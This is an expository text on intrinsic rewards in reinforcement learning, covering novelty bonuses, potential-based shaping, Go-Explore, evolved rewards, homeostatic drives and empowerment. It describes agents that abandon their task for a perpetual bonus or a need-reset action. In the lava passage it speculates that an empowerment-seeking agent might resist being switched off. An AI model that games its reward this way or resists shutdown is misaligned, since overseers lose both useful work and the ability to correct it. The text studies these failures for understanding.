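An agent trained on a weighted sum of two rewards has no rule that the task comes first. Suppose completing the task pays 1 and ends the episode, while a television pays a bonus of 0.25 at every step for as long as the agent watches. With a weight of b on the bonus and a discount rate of 0.99, watching for ever is worth

0.25b × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.25b / 0.01 = 25b

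Once b exceeds 0.04, an agent that maximises its return will watch television and never do the task. This threshold applies only if the task gives its reward immediately. If the reward were 350 steps away, like the vest in *Doom*, its discounted value at the start would be only 0.03, and a b of about 0.0012 would be enough to make the agent choose television instead.

The essay *Goal Hijacking* distinguishes this from reward hacking because it can happen even if the bonus measures exactly what its designers intended. A vast world full of new places could distract an agent as easily as a television. The same reasoning applies to any bonus that never runs out, such as one a language model might earn for confidence in its own text.

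No weight suits every task, so choosing a small one is not a general remedy. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) points out that the right weight depends on the range of the task's rewards. Its experiments could reuse one weight for several mazes only because the rewards in those mazes were of similar size.

A bonus that fades is safer. After 10,000 pseudo-visits, Bellemare and colleagues' bonus falls to 0.0005 per step, so staying put forever would be worth at most 0.05 at a discount rate of 0.99. Separate discount rates also help. Burda and colleagues estimated the future game score and the future bonus separately, then added the estimates. Performance improved greatly when they raised the discount rate for the score to 0.999 and kept the rate for the bonus at 0.99. In the example above, the bonus would then need a weight of about 0.028, instead of about 0.0012, to displace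 a task 350 steps away.

Their agent still did things that nobody had asked for. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it would often keep interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and so were rare in the agent's experience. The bonus formula explains this apparent thrill-seeking without any such motive, though few people would have predicted it from the formula.

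### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one type of bonus cannot displace the task. The method, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a fixed number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bonus adds a state's potential when the agent enters it and subtracts the same potential when the agent leaves. If the final state has a potential of zero, everything cancels over an episode except the potential of the starting state. That potential is the same for every policy, so the bonus changes all their total rewards by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best.

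Suppose the television room has a potential of 1 and everywhere else has 0, with γ at 0.99. Entering the room brings a bonus of 0.99. Each further step inside brings a penalty of 0.01, and leaving brings a penalty of 1. The discounted total is zero whether the agent leaves at once or stays forever. The bonus can draw the agent into the room, but the agent gains nothing overall by staying.

Novelty does not fit this formula directly because a state's novelty changes with what the agent has already seen. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues proposed a method that handles this. The agent receives its intrinsic rewards as usual during an episode, then loses their discounted total at the last step, so the best policy is the same as it would be without them. However, the final deduction has to undo the discounting, which can make it very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1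 from the start of a 1,000-step episode takes a deduction of about 23,000. Numbers that large may make learning harder. Both methods ensure that the bonus does not make another policy better, but the agent may still fail to find the best one.

### Keeping the bonus out of the final policy

The agents that later beat random network distillation by the widest margins did not learn to maximise a bonus. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that bonus-driven agents lose track of promising places and fail to return to them, partly because they keep trying random actions on the way. Their program, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It restores a saved game from the archive, explores from there with random actions and saves any new situations it finds. A second phase trains a policy on the best routes, starting near the end of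 each route and working backwards.

Go-Explore quickly found ways for a simulated robot arm to put an object on a shelf. An agent with a count-based bonus never earned the reward for this task, even though it used the same description of the robot's situation and trained on 50 times as many frames.

Mhammedi and Cohan's method also restores saved games, but chooses among them differently. It runs many copies of a game in parallel with random actions. When one copy loses a life, the program replaces it with the surviving copy that has the highest score, using the error of random network distillation to break ties. Points are rare in these games, so the tie-breaker often determines which copy is chosen. When the researchers removed the tie-breaker, exploration failed. The method uses novelty to guide the search, but trains the final policy on the game score alone.

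| Average score | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* | *Venture* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | 1,188 |
| Random network distillation (2018) | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| Go-Explore (2020) | 43,791 | 6,954 | 2,281 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because an agent that learns from a bonus does not need to restore saved games, which a robot outside a simulator could not do.

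Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, manages without saved games and learns from a single running game. One of its networks learns features that change slowly as the agent plays and can therefore help to tell distant parts of the game apart. For each feature u, the agent trains two skills, one rewarded for raising it and the other for lowering it. Over n steps, the first skill earns

r = u(xₜ₊ₙ) − u(xₜ)

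To discourage skills that just follow a countdown timer or passing traffic, the features must also help predict the agent's actions, as in Pathak's encoder. The intrinsic rewards train the skills, while a separate network learns only from the game score when to use a skill and when to take a single action.

On ten difficult Atari games, Wayfarer outperformed earlier agents that also learn from a single running game without a model of it. Its largest gains came in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In *Private Eye*, it learned a skill for reaching a gun about 600 correct decisions away. In *Pitfall!*, it learned to cross a deadly puddle and jump over holes, but never scored above zero.

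## Evolved rewards: simulated animals and the question of whose reward it is

Engineers wrote every reward formula described so far. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) used a computer search instead. The search tried thousands of reward functions on simple simulated animals that needed to eat, looking for the one that led to the most meals. The best ones also rewarded actions that did not themselves provide food, such as opening boxes. The search was a crude model of the evolution that gave real animals their drives, so it bears on whether a reward can be an agent's own if the agent did not choose it.

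### The optimal reward problem

Fitness in these simulations is the number of meals the learner eats, whereas in biology it is roughly reproductive success. The learner receives only the reward, never its fitness score.

1. It takes one candidate reward function.
2. It puts a learner that knows nothing into a randomly drawn environment, where the learner spends a whole lifetime trying to increase that reward.
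3. It counts the meals in that lifetime.
4. It repeats this in many environments and averages the counts.

The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average:

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a learner's life with reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over environments and chance events.

The most obvious candidate is what Singh and colleagues call the fitness-based reward. It has one value when the animal has just eaten and a lower value at all other times. The optimal reward cannot do worse than this one, since this one is among the candidates, so the experiments tested whether another candidate could do better.

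### Thirst

Both experiments in the 2009 paper took place on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. In the first experiment, one corner had food and another had water. These corners varied between environments but stayed the same for the animal's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Eating added 1 to the animal's fitness and satisfied its hunger for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

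The search covered 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the animal was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. If the penalty was too large, the animal avoided getting thirsty but ate too rarely.

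An animal with the fitness-based reward can also learn to drink, but it has to discover that drinking now makes a meal possible several steps later. The thirst penalty makes drinking worthwhile immediately. The animal then only has to learn where the water is, which no reward function could specify because the location varies.

### Boxes with nothing in them

The second experiment had two boxes in place of the food and water. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the animal ate it on the step right after opening the box. Open boxes closed again at random, after ten steps on average. In one version of the experiment, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The search tried 54,000 reward functions. A follow-up from 2010, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, lists the best rewards for this version:

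| Situation | Best reward | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the fitness-based reward, the animal gets the same reward whenever it is hungry, so it has no reason to practise opening boxes before food appears. Under the best reward, a hungry animal gets slightly more reward just after opening a box. It spends the first half of its life running between the empty boxes and opening them, which an observer who saw only that half would probably call play. It can then eat efficiently as soon as there is food.

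With the best reward, the animal also ate from both boxes in turn, whereas with the fitness-based reward it mostly waited beside one. With some other reward functions, the animals kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

The gap between the best reward and the fitness measure was largest in an experiment that Singh and colleagues added in 2010. A simulated bird hunted for a worm at the end of one of three dead-end corridors. The bird could see the worm only when it reached the worm's square, and whenever it ate one, a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its route with a model that did not record which corridors it had just searched, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before.

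Each candidate reward had two parts, one for eating and one for doing something the bird had not done recently. The second part was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. It is zero for an immediate repetition, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms eaten |
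|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to recency as to eating, and it kept the bird searching the corridors systematically. Potential-based shaping could not have achieved this because it doesn't change which policy is best, and for a bird with this faulty model, the best policy under the eating reward is to stay stuck.

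Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, traced the gap to the agent's limits. They let a bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan, and searched for the best reward at each planning depth. A bird that planned zero steps ahead acted at random whatever its reward. One that planned eight or more steps ahead could always find the worm, and the eating reward worked as well as any other. At depths in between, the recency reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would never need a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

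The best reward need not resemble curiosity. In another of their experiments, the direct route to the food led through a dark room where the agent could not tell two squares apart, so its model of the room was always wrong. An agent rewarded only for eating kept going in and coming out on the same side. The best reward included a heavy penalty for being where the model was systematically wrong. An agent with this reward took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for the first agent. Many of the game-playing agents described earlier were rewarded for prediction errors, and such a reward might have drawn this agent into the room.

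These results give designers a practical reason to reward an agent for something other than what they want from it. But a given mismatch helps only agents with particular limits, so a reward that works well for a weak planner may work badly for a stronger one.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic as a matter of degree

Singh and colleagues, like Barto in his later account, hold that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside it, so they cannot define extrinsic reward as reward that comes from outside the animal.

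In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in a reward for exploring, just as it built in a reward for eating. They cite two kinds of evidence against the alternative, that curiosity is learned because exploring has led to food. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned this connection. Second, a learned reward loses its effect unless the original reward follows it often enough, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without any such pairing.

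The remaining difference between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards is how directly the rewarded activity serves fitness. Sex serves it more directly than childhood play does, but both only tend to lead to reproductive success. The 2009 experiments show how hard it is to draw a line between the two kinds of reward. Singh and colleagues call the thirst penalty extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic, although neither drinking nor opening a box increases fitness by itself.

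This scale is based on what a reward is good for, and Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition is based on how an agent calculates it, so the two can classify the same reward differently. For example, a curiosity bonus calculated from prediction errors is intrinsic by their definition even when curiosity is the most direct way to get food.

### "Somebody else chose it"

If a robot's reward belongs to the engineer who chose it and not to the robot, then by the same reasoning an animal's hunger doesn't belong to the animal, because evolution selected it. Sorg and colleagues explicitly treat evolution as the designer.

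Whether a reward came from an engineer or from evolution seems to make no difference to the animal that has it, even though an engineer wants something and evolution does not. Suppose an engineer writes a reward table for one simulated animal, and a search happens to find the same table for another. The two animals would learn and behave alike, and it is hard to see how anything could matter to one and not to the other. In practice, the two origins also overlap. Singh and colleagues chose the fitness measure and the ingredients from which the search could build a reward, and they included recency because they expected it to help.

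The comparison with evolution refutes the objection but shows little else. Hunger may be an animal's own concern for reasons unrelated to who or what selected it, and those reasons may not apply to a robot.

### Butlin on what makes a learner an agent

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that programs trained by reinforcement learning have goals, regardless of who specified the reward. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to respond to a feature of its surroundings through an internal state that indicates that feature. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, and so does a program that learns to label photographs of pandas. Butlin thinks the theory is wrong to count the program, because it does not pursue anything.

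He adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system comes to produce an output because of what the output makes possible later. A labelling program cannot learn this way, since its answer has no effect on which photograph comes next. A reinforcement learner can. A common method is to keep an estimate Q(s,a) of the future reward that follows from action a in state s, and to adjust it in the direction of the error

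R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where R is the immediate reward and Q(s′,a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state. Suppose opening a door pays nothing, but there is food behind it. Once the agent has found the food, its estimate for walking through the open door rises. The next time it opens the door, the result is a state with a high estimate, so its estimate for opening the door rises too. From then on, the agent opens the door because of what comes afterwards.

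For Butlin, goals come from a history of learning to choose outputs for their later reward, much as biological functions come from a history of natural selection. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier hearts spread. A heart has no goals, though, because it has not learned in this way. On this account, a program trained only to copy a reinforcement learner's moves would not be an agent, even if it behaved identically, because it would lack that history.

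By Butlin's test, computing an intrinsic reward is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. The test excludes programs that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because their choices do not change the situation they face next. The robot dog on the play mat would probably fail too, despite its intrinsic reward, because its program took only the next reward into account and its toys came to rest after every action. The robot that collects soda cans would pass, although its reward is extrinsic. Butlin means agency in a minimal sense, so an agent can have a goal by his standard without anything mattering to it.

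### Needs that come from staying alive

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) accept that evolution explains where an organism's reward functions come from but deny that it explains agency. Natural selection can work only on things that already maintain themselves and reproduce, so it cannot explain how they do so. Hamidi and Deacon trace an organism's goals to its bodily needs, and those needs to the matter and energy its metabolism requires. If metabolism stops, the organism drifts towards equilibrium with its surroundings and dies. They therefore hold that a theory of agency must begin with an embodied agent whose own survival is at stake.

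A simulated animal's reward has no need behind it, which is a better reason to doubt that the reward is its own than the fact that an engineer chose it. An animal that lost its sense of hunger would still need food, but a simulated bird without its reward function would need nothing. The bird that ate about one worm and the bird that ate 409 both lived for exactly 10,000 steps, because meals affected only a score that the researchers kept.

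Hamidi and Deacon present self-maintenance as necessary for agency but not enough to explain human agency. Even its necessity can be disputed. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers a related claim, that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests required for experiences that feel good or bad. He objects that animals have such experiences about reproduction and other events beyond their own bodies. If conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system, and non-living systems can replicate the internal processes behind these experiences, then being alive should not be required. Hamidi and Deacon's supporters could reply that metabolism is one of the internal processes that matter, and that a program which copies only an animal's signals leaves it out.

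### Reward as a return to balance

Homeostatic reinforcement learning ties reward to the state of a body, which seems to bring a machine closer to having needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe a body by a list of variables, such as temperature and blood glucose, each with an ideal value or set point. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

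D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

Here hᵢ is the current value of a variable and hᵢ* is its set point. The exponents n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. With n = 4, m = 2 and a single variable, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point.

Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 3. An animal at 4 has a drive of 36. The meal takes it to 7, where the drive is 9, so the reward is 27. If the animal starts at 7, the same meal lowers the drive from 9 to 0, so the reward is 9. An animal already at 10 overshoots to 13 and receives a reward of −9. The formula explains why food is more rewarding to a hungry animal and why overeating can be unpleasant.

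Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal which maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the set points. The result depends on discounting. Suppose one animal's drive falls from 36 to 0 in one step, while another's rises from 36 to 100 and then falls to 0. Without discounting, both earn 36 in total, although the second might have died on the way. With a discount rate of 0.9, the first still earns 36 but the second earns only −64 + 0.9 × 100 = 26.

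The theory also covers actions that animals take before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin cite, animals were given the same cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, because their bodies had begun to compensate in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned to do the same.

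### Whether a simulated body has anything to lose

An agent that can reset its own needs may stop doing useful things to meet them. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents in a small maze three simulated needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. The needs grew over time, and agents earned reward for relieving them, in addition to the reward for finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs. When Metoyer added an action that set all three needs to zero, they learned it in 2 of 80.

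The agents could have earned more reward by completing the task. Total relief can never exceed the starting drive, which was 0.75, and completing the task could earn more than that in each of 200 sampled mazes. The ideal strategy was to press the reset once or twice and then go to the goal, but the trained agents' choices remained close to random. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, agents completed the task again in every run. The failure therefore came from the learning process, and a designer could not have predicted it by working out which behaviour the reward favours.

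Animals can also bypass their needs, and Singh and colleagues mention that well-fed animals work eagerly for electrical stimulation of the brain. But an animal that suppresses its hunger without eating will starve. In Metoyer's maze, suppressing a need is the same as meeting it, because the need is only a number used in the reward formula. When a need reaches its maximum, it stays there and the agent continues until time runs out.

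Other recent designs try to give failure more serious consequences. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), a simulated agent in a social environment has a level of health, and its drive rises as its expected remaining life gets shorter. Its actions can slow the loss of health but cannot return it to a set point, so the agent can suffer a permanent loss unless somebody restarts the program.

The designer of a simulated body also decides whether the agent's reward depends on the needs of others. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) presents homeostatic learning as a way to produce agents that look after others. In the work it cites, however, agents learned to help a partner only when their designers had included the partner's needs in the agents' own drive function.

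A physical robot may have more at stake. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes that machines monitor variables such as energy, heat and motor strain, and subtract a penalty from the reward when these leave a safe range. The paper suggests this may keep success at a task from making up for severe damage. Subtraction alone cannot guarantee that, because a large enough task reward outweighs any fixed penalty, but the design also lets the variables influence the robot's choices directly. Unlike the needs in Metoyer's maze, overheating can destroy a motor regardless of what the reward formula registers. The robot would then have lost something real, though it would still depend on people to build and repair it, which an organism does not.

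## Empowerment: agents rewarded for how much they could change

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment, which depends only on how much an agent's actions could affect what it later observes. Unlike homeostatic reinforcement learning, it therefore doesn't need anyone to supply a list of bodily variables and a set point for each. In *Empowerment*, they argued that empowerment applies to any agent that can sense and act.

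A single mistake can kill an animal, and populations are often small, so a species can learn very little from deaths alone about how to behave in each situation. Klyubin and colleagues therefore hypothesised that animals benefit from a general measure of how good a situation is, which works during their own lifetimes. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do, so each does well to seek it. Othello players similarly improved when they began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

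The hypothesis remains unproven. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their introduction to the field, *Empowerment*, defend only a weak version for living things, in which animals without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, though they need not calculate it.

### Potential influence

The definition treats an agent's actions as a message and its later observations as the message received:

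E = maxₚ₍ₐ₎ I(A; S)

A is a sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading after the last of them, and I is the mutual information between the two, in bits. The agent chooses each sequence a with probability p(a), and the environment fixes p(s|a), the probability of reading s after sequence a. "Max" means the highest value of I over all possible p(a), which is called the capacity of the channel from A to S.

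Because of this maximisation, empowerment measures what an agent could do, not what it does. Suppose someone always leaves a working light switch on. The mutual information between switch and lamp is zero because neither ever varies, but the person's empowerment is 1 bit because they could turn the lamp off. The maximising p(a) is used only to score a situation. To choose an action, an empowerment-seeking agent typically works out which state each available action would lead to and picks the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment.

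Influence counts toward empowerment only if the agent can perceive it. A neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but Klyubin and colleagues point out that the patient will never know this without perceiving the effects.

Unlike the rewards for novelty and learning progress, empowerment does not fade with repeated visits if the agent already knows how its surroundings work. Salge and colleagues therefore present empowerment as a complement to curiosity. An agent with many options has no reason to explore further, even if it knows little about the rest of the world.

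### Counting cells on a grid

An agent on a square grid can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is. Its sensor gives its position. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about, so we can calculate it here by counting the cells the agent can reach.

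| Starting cell | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against one wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) gives the number of cells an agent can reach within n steps, when no walls are nearby, as 2n² + 2n + 1. An agent that starts in a corner and maximises empowerment will move away from the walls.

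Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose that half the time, a gust of wind drops the agent on one of the five cells at random, whatever it chose. The agent then reaches its intended cell with probability 0.6, and its one-step empowerment in the open falls from 2.32 to 0.55 bits. A corner sheltered from the wind would now be better, at 1.58 bits.

Even a device with a hundred buttons scores zero if the agent sees the same thing whichever one it presses. The noisy television from the earlier maze therefore attracts this kind of agent much less. If the remote control switches to a random channel, the agent controls only whether the picture changes, which is worth at most 1 bit. A remote with ten working channel buttons is worth 3.32 bits, so an agent that seeks empowerment would choose the television it can control.

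### Computing it in a noisy world

When actions have uncertain results, the usual way to compute empowerment is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action the same probability. It then measures how much each action's results differ from the average results of all the actions, raises the probability of the actions that differ most, and repeats these two steps.

Suppose an agent can push a lever up, push it down, or spin it so that it lands up or down at random. If the agent chooses each action with probability one-third, each push scores 1 bit and the spin scores 0, for an average of 0.67 bits. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The first two rounds lower the probability of spinning to one-fifth and then one-ninth, and raise the average to 0.80 and then 0.89 bits. As the probability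 of spinning approaches zero, the average approaches the true capacity of 1 bit.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon, the number of steps considered. With five actions to choose from, there are 3,125 possible sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the algorithm as needing too much computation for a robot that has to calculate its empowerment while it acts.

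Robots also have sensors and motors with continuous values. Without noise, their empowerment could be infinite, because a real number can carry unlimited information. A common approximation assumes that readings change in proportion to motor commands, with bell-shaped noise added, and limits the total power P of the commands. The problem then splits into separate channels:

E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ)

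Here Pᵢ is the power assigned to channel i, and gᵢ is how strongly that channel responds relative to the noise. Power goes to the strongest channel first, then to weaker ones as the returns diminish. The calculation is fast, but Salge and colleagues warn that it blurs sudden changes, such as the moment an agent gets close enough to a box to push it.

### From empowerment to skills

In 2015, Mohamed and Rezende made the calculation practical for images by training a neural network, q, to guess from the outcome which actions the agent had taken. Its guesses give a lower limit on the mutual information:

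I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(A|S)]

In this formula, H(A) is the entropy of the actions and E[…] is an average. More accurate guesses bring the limit closer to the true value.

This idea led to unsupervised skill discovery, in which an agent learns a repertoire of behaviours without a task. In *Diversity Is All You Need*, Eysenbach and colleagues gave a simulated robot a random label, z, and trained a second network to guess the label from the states the robot visited. The robot's reward, written here in bits, was

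r = log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z)

With eight equally likely labels, p(z) is one-eighth. The robot earns 3 bits for reaching a state from which the network can identify the label with certainty, and nothing for a state that leaves the network guessing at chance. It learns to behave differently for each label so that the network can tell them apart. Simulated robots learned to walk and jump in this way, with no reward for either. But the formula does not require skills to be useful, so eight slightly different poses could earn the full reward if the network could distinguish them.

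An agent that follows the original empowerment proposal can sit still in a place where it has many options. In skill discovery, the agent earns its reward by performing skills, so it has to act on those options.

### Mazes, pendulums and staircases

Klyubin and colleagues first calculated empowerment for every cell of a 10-by-10 maze. With a horizon of five steps, it ranged from 3.46 bits, where the agent could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits, where it could reach 46. Cells with high ten-step empowerment also tended to have short average distances to the rest of the maze. A local calculation can therefore indicate how close a cell is to the rest of the maze, but only if the maze beyond the horizon is similar to the part within it.

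Jung, Polani and Stone applied the measure to balancing problems in 2011. A simulated motor swung a hanging pendulum up and held it upright, although the reward did not specify that position. The same method controlled a double pendulum and a model bicycle. Salge and colleagues report that the states people usually set as goals in these problems have high empowerment. They also point out that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek a goal state that offers few options. Empowerment would therefore be a poor reward for a robot that has to park in a narrow bay.

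In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), Salge, Glackin and Polani let agents rebuild their surroundings. The world was 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high, and the bottom 5 layers were earth. For each possible action, the program tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 further steps and counted the different places where the agent could end up. The agent then took the action with the highest count.

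The researchers gave the same program to agents with different bodies. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases. One that could fly usually cleared a shaft through the middle. One that could not climb usually stayed where it was, because it could not have climbed back out of a hole. Its score still included the places it could have reached by digging, because empowerment counts options that the agent will never take.

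In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the land. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the lava and walked across. It did this without planning a bridge, by always choosing the next action that would leave it the most options. Dying carried no penalty, but the agent still avoided the lava because a dead agent's actions no longer change anything. The curious game-players avoided death because it sent them back to a familiar screen. An agent that avoids death to keep its options open might resist being switched off for the same reason.

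When the lava began to spread over the whole surface, agents that started in identical worlds saved themselves in different ways. One ended up on an island in the lava, one dug tunnels and one stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. The runs differed only in which random sequences the program tried. The designers knew the formula, the world and the agent's body, but they could not have predicted which of these structures a given run would produce.

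When several agents share a world, the result also depends on how their options interact. Salge and colleagues describe some settings in which one agent can gain empowerment only by reducing another's, and others in which all the agents do well when each pursues its own.

### How horizon and sensors change what the agent seeks

The designer still chooses what empowerment measures, for instance by setting the horizon, even though Klyubin and colleagues describe it as independent of any task. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a tiny room has the same score as one in an open field. With a very long horizon, the agent can reach any cell of the 100-cell maze from any other, so every cell scores 6.64 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful being finds no place better than another.

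The choice of sensors matters just as much. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on an open grid and calculated five-step empowerment for the cells around it:

| What the agent senses | Fixed box | Pushable box |
|---|---|---|
| Its own position | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Its own position and the box's | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A fixed box slightly lowers the score of nearby cells because it blocks some paths. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the box makes no difference. If it can also see the box, it has the most options close to the box and will approach it, even though the formula is the same. The agents in the block world built staircases partly because Salge and colleagues counted only the agent's location. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit, with a matrix that selects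 which parts of the future the agent seeks to control.

Stronger motors can also reverse an agent's preferences. Suppose one situation offers a single channel with g = 10 and another offers two channels with g = 4 each. With a total power of 1, the first scores higher, at 1.73 bits to 1.58. With a total power of 4, the second scores higher, at 3.17 bits to 2.68. The simulated pendulum showed the same effect. It swung itself upright with a weak motor, but with a stronger one it could stay hanging at the bottom, because it could reach everywhere from there.

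All these calculations assume that the agent knows what its actions do. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, based on how the world works, from subjective empowerment, based on the agent's beliefs. An agent that wrongly believes a disconnected light switch works has 1 bit of subjective empowerment and no objective empowerment. Underestimating empowerment may be more damaging. An unexplored place can look noisy to an agent just because its model of the place is poor, so the agent may stay away and never discover how much it could do there.

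### Plasticity, the influence of the world on the agent

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Abel and colleagues define plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its later actions, the reverse of the influence in empowerment. They measure it with the same kind of quantity as empowerment, and their main result is that more of one can limit the other.

Suppose an agent takes one yes-or-no action and receives one yes-or-no observation at each of ten steps. The sequences of actions and observations can share at most 10 bits of information. That shared information is divided between empowerment, the influence of actions on later observations, and plasticity, the influence of observations on later actions. If the agent only copies random observations into its next actions, plasticity takes up almost all of the 10 bits, leaving little for empowerment.

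An agent with many possible actions and detailed observations is far from this limit, so it can have plenty of both empowerment and responsiveness. The result does not imply that every gain in empowerment makes an agent less responsive, but designers have reason to check, because an agent rewarded only for empowerment earns nothing for responding to its observations unless doing so increases its options.

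### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Most experiments offer only a few choices, which makes it hard to test whether people seek empowerment when they explore. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) used Crafter, a game similar to *Minecraft* in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. The preprint of *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* analyses data from 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, out of 51 children recruited. Participants played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal and no visible score.

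The researchers also trained 13 agents on each of three rewards. The first was for reaching varied states, the second was for novelty as a form of information gain, and the third, an extrinsic reward, was for staying alive and unlocking the game's achievements. Adults outscored both kinds of intrinsically rewarded agents on every measure of exploration. The agents needed more than 100 times as much play as humans to perform similarly.

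The researchers then used the players' records to calculate how varied their states were, how much information they gained and how empowered they were. In the preprint, people with more varied states and more empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain showed no such relationship. In the version Lidayan, Du and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, all three measures correlated with progress in both adults and children, though the correlation with information gain was weaker in children. The variety of states rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty may be a better guide early in exploration and control a better guide later.

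The study is correlational, and no agent was trained on an empowerment reward, so it cannot show that people were seeking empowerment. The researchers also measured empowerment one step ahead, from the actions each player had tried, and added it up over states, treating untried actions as having random results. A player who did more would therefore tend to score higher on empowerment and unlock more achievements, whatever their motive. Prior experience may have helped too, since 77 per cent of the children and 54 per cent of the adults had played *Minecraft*.

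### Estimates for language-model agents

Researchers have also begun to use empowerment to evaluate agents that were never rewarded for it. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2026), Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner propose a method called EELMA for agents that act through text. It turns descriptions of situations and actions into lists of numbers, then trains neural networks to identify which later situation follows from which earlier one. It estimates empowerment by measuring how much better the networks do when they are also given the action.

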